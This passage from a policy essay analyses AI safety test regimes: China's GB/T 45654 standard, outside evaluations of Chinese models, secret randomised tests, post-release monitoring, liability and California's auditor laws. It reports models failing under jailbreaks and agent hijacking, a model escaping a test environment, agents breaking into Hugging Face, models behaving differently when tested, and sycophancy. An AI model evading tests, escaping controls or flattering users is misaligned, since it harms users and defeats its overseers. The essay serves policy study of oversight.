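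A state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also runs safety assessments and publishes the results. The assessments include tests of coding models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). But companies are invited rather than required to take part, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline.

### Outside tests of Chinese models

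The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has tested several Chinese models on properties that GB/T 45654 omits. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company released in June 2026, more than seven months after the standard took effect.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on 10 tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. GLM-5.2 resisted this better than the other open-weight models, and none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried succeeded.

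CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models through their developers' services with extra filters switched on, which favours the American models. However, the Chinese standard applies to a model's output before any further processing. If Z.ai released the same version that it uses in China, the safety training behind its required score should be in the files that CAISI downloaded.

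Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had similar weaknesses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on that network in one of ten attempts. The Straits Times reports that it also got around the barriers of a British test environment in August.

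The worst result concerns a risk the standard does partly cover. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tried to get DeepSeek V4 Pro to help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and its safeguards failed almost completely in every area. Promoting terrorism is one of the standard's 31 risk types, so the gap here may lie more in the testing method than in the list of risks. Under GB/T 45654, providers are supposed to watch for malicious inputs, but their question banks don't have to include jailbreaks. A model could therefore pass on plainly worded questions but fail when the same questions are disguised.

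Language may matter too. CAISI asked an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. Providers have to test every language their service supports, and Moonshot may have concentrated on Chinese because most of its users in China speak it. The difference could also come from the model's ordinary training text, since writing in Chinese is more likely to repeat the official view.

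CAISI is not neutral. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, 2025). Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, has less reason to make Chinese models look bad, and it tests models from several countries the same way.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises Concordia's monitoring of 15 developers for the third quarter of 2025. Only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty. Concordia also tracks a risk index for each family of models. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell, while those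 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low throughout.

More recent headlines from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* are mixed. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. But Concordia AI had just launched a new version of its monitoring platform, and the indices may rise when models become more capable even if their safeguards don't weaken.

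### What Chinese developers compete on

Price is the most visible form of competition. CAISI (2026) compared the cost of solving the same tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

Developers also compete on ability. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI found that it matched one released about eight months earlier. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores but reported no results on safeguards or agent security. If Chinese developers were competing on these, they would presumably publish their scores.

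Another selling point is open weights, which let customers download a model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. Weaker restrictions can therefore attract customers with legitimate needs, but they also attract attackers, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

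Some developers have begun to add restrictions. Concordia's headlines from September and October mention a staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks. GB/T 45654 had not changed, so the test can't be the reason for these steps. The developers may have been responding to criticism from abroad or preparing for the stricter rules that Chinese officials were discussing.

Companion chatbots, which play a friend or partner, compete on something closer to sycophancy. MiniMax, another of the standard's drafters, runs a popular companion app in China called Xingye. A companion that always agrees and never ends the conversation may keep users longer, and GB/T 45654 gives its developer little reason to avoid this design, though it does let parents limit how long children use a service. The standard would count a reply that encourages self-harm as a failure, but not dependence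 that builds up over months of pleasant replies.

The CAC has since regulated these services separately, in rules on human-like interactive AI that took effect in July 2026. The draft it published for comment in December 2025 prohibited providers from making psychological control or addiction a design goal, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Regulators evidently did not expect the general test to address emotional dependence. But companion apps are also popular in the United States, so their growth in China is not evidence that the test pushed companies towards them.

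### Other explanations for the gaps

The outside evaluations don't show that the required test caused developers to neglect untested properties. GLM-5.2 did better than other Chinese models on some of those properties. Safety might have improved faster without the test, but there is no good earlier period to compare with. GB/T 45654 took effect in November 2025, but its 2024 predecessor already covered much the same risks when developers were building most of the models that outsiders have tested.

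Another possible explanation is that US export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, which may leave its developers with less computing power for safety training. They may also rely more on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A distilled model can pick up the original's skills without all its safeguards. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* repeats a White House official's accusation that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. The article, written by a former US official, argues for tighter restrictions on Chinese developers and doesn't estimate how much distillation affects safety.

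Chip limits could also make displacement worse, as a fixed budget did in the earlier worked example. The chip limits and the test would then both contribute to the gap.

The Chinese market differs in other ways. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, well below the $500 million at which California's heaviest duties begin, and a company of that size might do little voluntary testing in any country. Open weights also rule out some of the protections American companies use, because a developer can't filter requests sent to a copy running on someone else's computer. But open weights may not explain the whole gap. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests after a jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. The American models included gpt-oss,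 an open-weight model from OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

Chinese law punishes companies for distributing banned political content whether or not they have passed a test, so DeepSeek and Alibaba would still need staff to keep their chatbots from criticising the Communist Party if the CAC abolished its question banks. The test probably affects how they organise and document that work more than how much of it they do. It may therefore take less effort away from weapons safeguards than one might expect from its long list of political questions.

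Developers in countries without a common test have similar gaps. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and Baswa, 2025) tested ten commercial models on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safeguards varied greatly, and a model from the French company Mistral did worst. In Concordia's monitoring, the model family whose loss-of-control risk rose sharply was Grok, from the American company xAI. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings covered nine companies, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that preventing highly capable systems from escaping human control was a weak point across the industry. Something other than a common test must explain the gaps at Mistral and xAI, and it may explain much of the gap in China too.

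## Test designs and rules meant to limit displacement

China's must-answer questions limit over-refusal because the drafters of the standard foresaw that side effect and found a way to measure it. Regulators can't do this for side effects they haven't thought of or don't know how to measure. Researchers and legislators have proposed other remedies, some for gaming and some for neglect, but a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

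### Withholding the questions or the subjects

A regulator can keep only the test questions secret, or it can also hide which properties it will test. If developers know that a test covers weapons but haven't seen the questions, they can't train on the exact items, which makes the test harder to game. But they still know that nobody will check for sycophancy. In the earlier worked example, making gaming harder increased the loss of safety on untested properties, because the developer had to do more real work on the tested one. To reduce neglect of untested properties, the regulator has to leave developers unsure what it will test.

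*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a three-step game. The regulator announces how it will pick and score test tasks, the developer trains its model, and the regulator then draws the tasks and publishes the score. The developer wants a high score, while the regulator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to the public, including tasks the regulator has never thought of. The developer may know about some of the tasks the regulator has missed, because large companies have private tests.

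If the regulator publishes a fixed list of test tasks, the developer trains for that list. The paper proves that no such list can guarantee the best result for the public unless it covers everything that matters. If the regulator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer does best by preparing for every task it thinks might be on the list, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. A developer that thinks weapons, hacking, privacy and sycophancy are equally likely to be tested has a reason to work on all four.

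The public's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4 × B × D

B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on the same task. D measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from what matters to the public. If four properties matter equally, at 25% each, and the developer puts their chances of being tested at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, D is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. The loss is then at most 0.8 × B. This guarantee is weak because the loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula rules nothing out once D reaches 0.25.

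Part of the benefit also depends on the developer overestimating what the regulator can test. If the regulator has no test for sycophancy, the developer works on sycophancy only as long as it believes there might be one. A public agency would struggle to keep up that impression, since its budget and staff are usually public. It could avoid bluffing by publishing a long list of properties it can test and drawing a few of them for each model.

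The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied a similar idea in 2018, for a worker with two tasks. Leaving the worker unsure how much each task will count makes effort more balanced but pay riskier.

Developers would face the same kind of risk. In an invented example, a regulator has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 80, and a model averages 85 points across all the tasks, with a standard deviation of 20. If the regulator draws four tasks at random, the model will fail about 30% of the time even though its overall average is above the pass mark. With 25 tasks, it will fail about 8% of the time. A developer that couldn't launch a product because of an unlucky draw would probably sue. Scores are also harder to compare when developers are tested on different tasks.

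Drawing more tasks in each round makes the score more reliable, but it also shows developers more of what the regulator tends to test, and they specialise in it. In the model, the limit on the public's loss rises in proportion to m ÷ (m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed and N is the number that exist. If N is 400, this fraction reaches 9% after ten rounds of four tasks and 38% after ten rounds of 25.

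The regulator can slow this process only by finding gaps in its own list, for instance through users' complaints, and adding tasks to fill them. The faster it does this, the more tasks it can reveal. When updating is already fast, doubling the rate lets the regulator reveal about 40% more tasks per round.

Truong and colleagues tested these predictions in a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam-style questions. They reduced the questions to eight underlying skills and gave the simulated regulator tests for only four. A developer that knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best result for the public. It did not come close when the test was published, no matter how many tasks the regulator used. Over 200 rounds, the public's loss kept growing if the regulator never updated its list, but peaked and then shrank if it did.

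No real developer took part in the simulation, and the eight skills concern knowledge rather than safety. The simulation also gave each simulated developer a fixed capacity to divide among skills, which builds in the tradeoff that randomisation is meant to manage. Updating may be slow in practice. According to the paper, HELM, a public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to check, so the public has to trust whoever runs them.

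Secrecy doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being evaluated, as Volkswagen's software could.

### Several measures with expiry dates

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues against combining several results into a single safety score, because a gain on one property can hide a loss on another. It proposes keeping the measures separate and choosing ones that constrain each other. In its example of automated hiring, one measure checks whether the software picks suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it still works for new kinds of applicants.

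If a weapons test came with separate limits on sycophancy and over-refusal, a developer couldn't offset a bad result on one with a good result on another. Separate limits are the most direct remedy for neglect, and manufacturers responded quickly when IIHS added the passenger's side to its crash test. But they protect only the properties on the list, and they cause more acceptable models to fail by mistake. If each of ten tests fails an acceptable model 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the model has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Allowing a second attempt would help acceptable models, but would also give unsafe ones another chance to pass by luck.

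The essay's other proposal is a sunset clause, which makes an evaluation framework expire unless someone confirms that it still measures what it should. Regulators would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models with almost identical scores, or test questions that have turned up in training data. The clause is mainly a remedy for gaming. The essay gives good examples of tests that lost their value, such as several standard benchmarks that OpenAI disclosed had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data. However, the essay has no evidence on whether expiry dates work.

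Some of the warning signs are ambiguous. For example, nearly all new cars now get the top rating in the original IIHS side-impact test, mostly because they have become safer. The essay also overstates its case by claiming that models adapt to a test while taking it, without human involvement. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, but a developer normally has to retrain a model before it can learn from the result.

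Letting a mandated test expire can make displacement harder to detect. To find out whether a weapons test has made sycophancy worse, someone has to measure sycophancy in the same way for years, and replacing the measure interrupts that record. Running the old and new tests side by side for a year would preserve the comparison but require testing twice. Expiry also carries a political risk, because a developer that dislikes a test only has to stop legislators from renewing it, rather than persuade them to repeal it. When the US government dropped its tar test for cigarettes, it adopted no replacement.

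### Measuring models after release

Regulators can also check what models do once people are using them, as the engineers who caught Volkswagen did with cars. A model that passes in the laboratory and fails in use has probably benefited from gaming, whether or not its developer intended it. Checks that also cover untested properties can detect neglect as well.

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on monitoring AI systems after release. According to Gasser and colleagues, it found that such monitoring receives far less attention and money than testing before release, and still lacks validated methods and even agreed terms. The report divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A weapons test before release would provide little information about human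 factors, the category that probably includes sycophancy.

The laws rely mostly on incident reports. Developers in California have to report only serious cases, such as those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Advocates of tighter rules want a lower threshold that would cover the recent break-ins by AI agents. Even a much lower threshold would miss a model that becomes slightly more flattering each month, because no single conversation looks like an incident.

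Judging developers by how many incidents they report can also punish careful ones. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents a year and notices 18 of them, while another has 50 and notices 10. If both report everything they notice, the safer developer looks worse. The second developer has less reason to improve its monitoring, since that would only add to its total.

A random sample of real conversations avoids this problem, and it needn't be large. If the share of sycophantic answers in suitable conversations rose from 10% to 14%, comparing about 1,000 such conversations from before the rise with 1,000 from afterward would detect the change about 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. Privacy and access are harder problems. Users may not want a regulator to read their conversations, and nobody can sample conversations with open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

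Agents produce far more material for investigators to read. The Next Web (2026) reports that the outside investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took six days instead of the planned two, even though an AI model read most of the 70,000 messages the agents had exchanged. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. Investigators who rely on such help for every incident will find it hard to stay independent.

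### Liability for harm that no test covers

If courts make developers pay for the harm their models cause, developers have a reason to prevent it whether or not a test covers it. In the earlier worked example, a safety floor of 1.2 cut untested safety from 0.67 to 0.4 because customers paid only 1 for each unit of it. If the threat of lawsuits raised the reward for each unit to 1.27, the developer would restore untested safety to 0.67 while still meeting the floor. Liability is therefore a remedy for neglect that doesn't require the regulator to know in advance what might go wrong.

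The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why liability isn't enough by itself. It works well when a company knows more than the regulator about its product's risks, but badly when the company couldn't pay for all the harm or the victims are unlikely to sue.

AI developers can escape paying for harm they cause, either because the damage exceeds their assets or because victims can't prove what caused their losses. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay at most $20 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Harm from sycophancy is hard to prove. If bad advice costs 10,000 users $5,000 each, the total harm is $50 million. But each user would have to show that the model's flattery caused the loss, and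 if only one in 100 sues and wins, the developer pays $500,000.

Liability should work best between these extremes, for harms that are large enough to sue over, small enough to pay for and easy to trace. Break-ins by AI agents fit this description, and they can be traced through server records. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The case may show whether courts will hold a developer responsible for a kind of harm that no law required it to test for.

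A required test can weaken liability if passing it becomes a defence in court. An early version of California's bill on outside verification would have given developers civil immunity for harm from any model that an approved private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2025). Once a model was certified, its developer would have had no legal reason to work on anything the certifier didn't check.

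The version that became law is more careful. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Lawyers aren't sure what that means. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The more protection an audit gives developers, the more reason they have to focus on what auditors check.

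### Who chooses and pays the tester

Illinois will require audits, but the developer will hire the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had also long hired their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a test of an alternative there.

Their two-year experiment covered 473 industrial plants. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

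Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

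This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers chose at random which plants faced the new rules. But they changed several things together, so the main result doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements or the accuracy bonus. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether an AI model could evade control.

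The experiment addressed false reporting, which has the same effect for a regulator as gaming. It was not designed to measure neglect. Honest scores could even increase neglect, as making gaming harder did in the worked example.

Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models for several developers, already describes pressure like that in Gujarat. In CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, he says that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they can keep working with them. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to give METR and three other organisations greater access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro, each has a different assignment. Apollo Research, for instance, will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and Transluce will look for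 gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. Four organisations with different assignments may notice problems that a single one would miss, but they all depend on OpenAI for access.

### One state test or several competing verifiers

Even if the government assigns and pays the testers, someone still has to design the test. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private companies do this. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators, which design their own tests and compete for customers. Every developer must hire one, and the government can withdraw the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the outcomes.

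The best argument for using private regulators is that governments lack the staff and speed to keep a technical test up to date. Private regulators can pay higher salaries and replace an outdated test within weeks. They also profit from finding cheaper or more accurate methods. And because their methods differ, they are less likely to all miss the same problems. When Europe tested cars on a single, gentle 20-minute driving cycle, every carmaker could tune its cars to that cycle.

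Supporters of a single state test reply that competing tests would remove most of a mandated test's usefulness. Nobody could compare two developers' results if different testing companies had used different methods, and an apparent rise in sycophancy might reflect a change of tester. With a single test, the state also has to earn a sceptical public's trust only once, while each private regulator would have to earn it separately.

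The strongest objection to private regulators is that developers will look for a lenient one. Suppose each regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer that can quietly approach five of them then has a 41% chance of getting at least one pass. The government could reduce this risk by making developers register every test before it starts.

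Private regulators may also become lenient to win customers. In 2013 Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel published a study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. The researchers argue that leniency is especially likely where garages can't compete freely on price. Competition among the testers themselves can then shift from price to how easy the inspection is.

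A market of private regulators depends heavily on whether the government can identify the lenient ones. If the goal is to reduce car crashes, the government can compare the crash records of each regulator's customers after a year or two. If the goal is to prevent a biological attack, a strict regulator and a careless one may both have perfect records until an attack happens. To tell them apart sooner, the government would have to retest a sample of models itself, as researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat, and it would need some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

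Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market in which the government pays private regulators, and warned against rewarding them only for catching unsafe developers. They recommend paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

Competing tests should limit neglect of untested areas more than a single state test would, because they don't all leave out the same things. A single state test should be better at preventing lenient testing. Competing tests limit neglect less if every developer learns what its own tester checks.

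### What California has enacted and what it may add

California's SB 813 borrows the idea of licensed private verifiers but leaves out most of the obligations. The June 2026 draft would have created a seven-member state commission to write minimum standards and "advanced" standards for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Alliance for Secure AI, which liked the second tier because it would give developers that exceed the minimum a credible way to show it. That would give careful developers a reason to stay above the minimum.

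Business groups objected. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge safety standards in medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, warned that other states were writing their own versions and that developers could face incompatible definitions of best practice.

The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations", which propose their own benchmarks and methods. It doesn't include the commission or the two tiers, and no developer has to use a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents a bonus for a pass, but a verifier still knows that a disappointed customer can switch to another verifier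 the next year.

A companion law, AB 1405, restricts auditors' conflicts of interest. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit companies' compliance with the state's AI laws. According to Mondaq, they may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their records for at least ten years. These rules make it harder for an auditor to hide dishonesty, but unlike the Gujarat experiment, they let the company choose and pay its auditor.

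Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered his officials to implement them faster and to recommend stronger measures with the help of four outside experts, including Hadfield. Their report, published in November, mainly proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

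| | Who sets the standard | Who designs the test | Who picks the verifier | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, June 2026 draft | State commission, in two tiers | Auditors, following the standards | Developer | No |
| SB 813 as enacted | State sets criteria for verifiers only | Each verifier | Developer | No |
| November 2026 recommendations | State | Licensed verifiers | Possibly the state | Yes |

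The recommendations combine the two approaches. The state would decide what developers have to achieve, and private verifiers would decide how to check it. If the state also assigned verifiers at random, developers couldn't choose a lenient one. They also wouldn't know in advance which verifier's methods they would face, so they would have a reason to prepare broadly, as in the model of Truong and colleagues. Results would again be harder to compare, because two developers could meet the same standard through different tests. The state could reduce this problem by requiring a small set of common questions in every evaluation.

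Several of the other proposals would improve measurement after release. CalMatters reports that developers would have to disclose critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that legal whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The broader protection could help expose neglect, because people who have moved from one safety project to another know what they left unfinished.

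The report covers only catastrophic risk. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors will make it easier to test for other harms later. Until then, the system could draw safety staff towards catastrophic risks, and none of the proposals CalMatters lists would require anyone to measure whether it does. The recommendations need the legislature's approval, and lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers.
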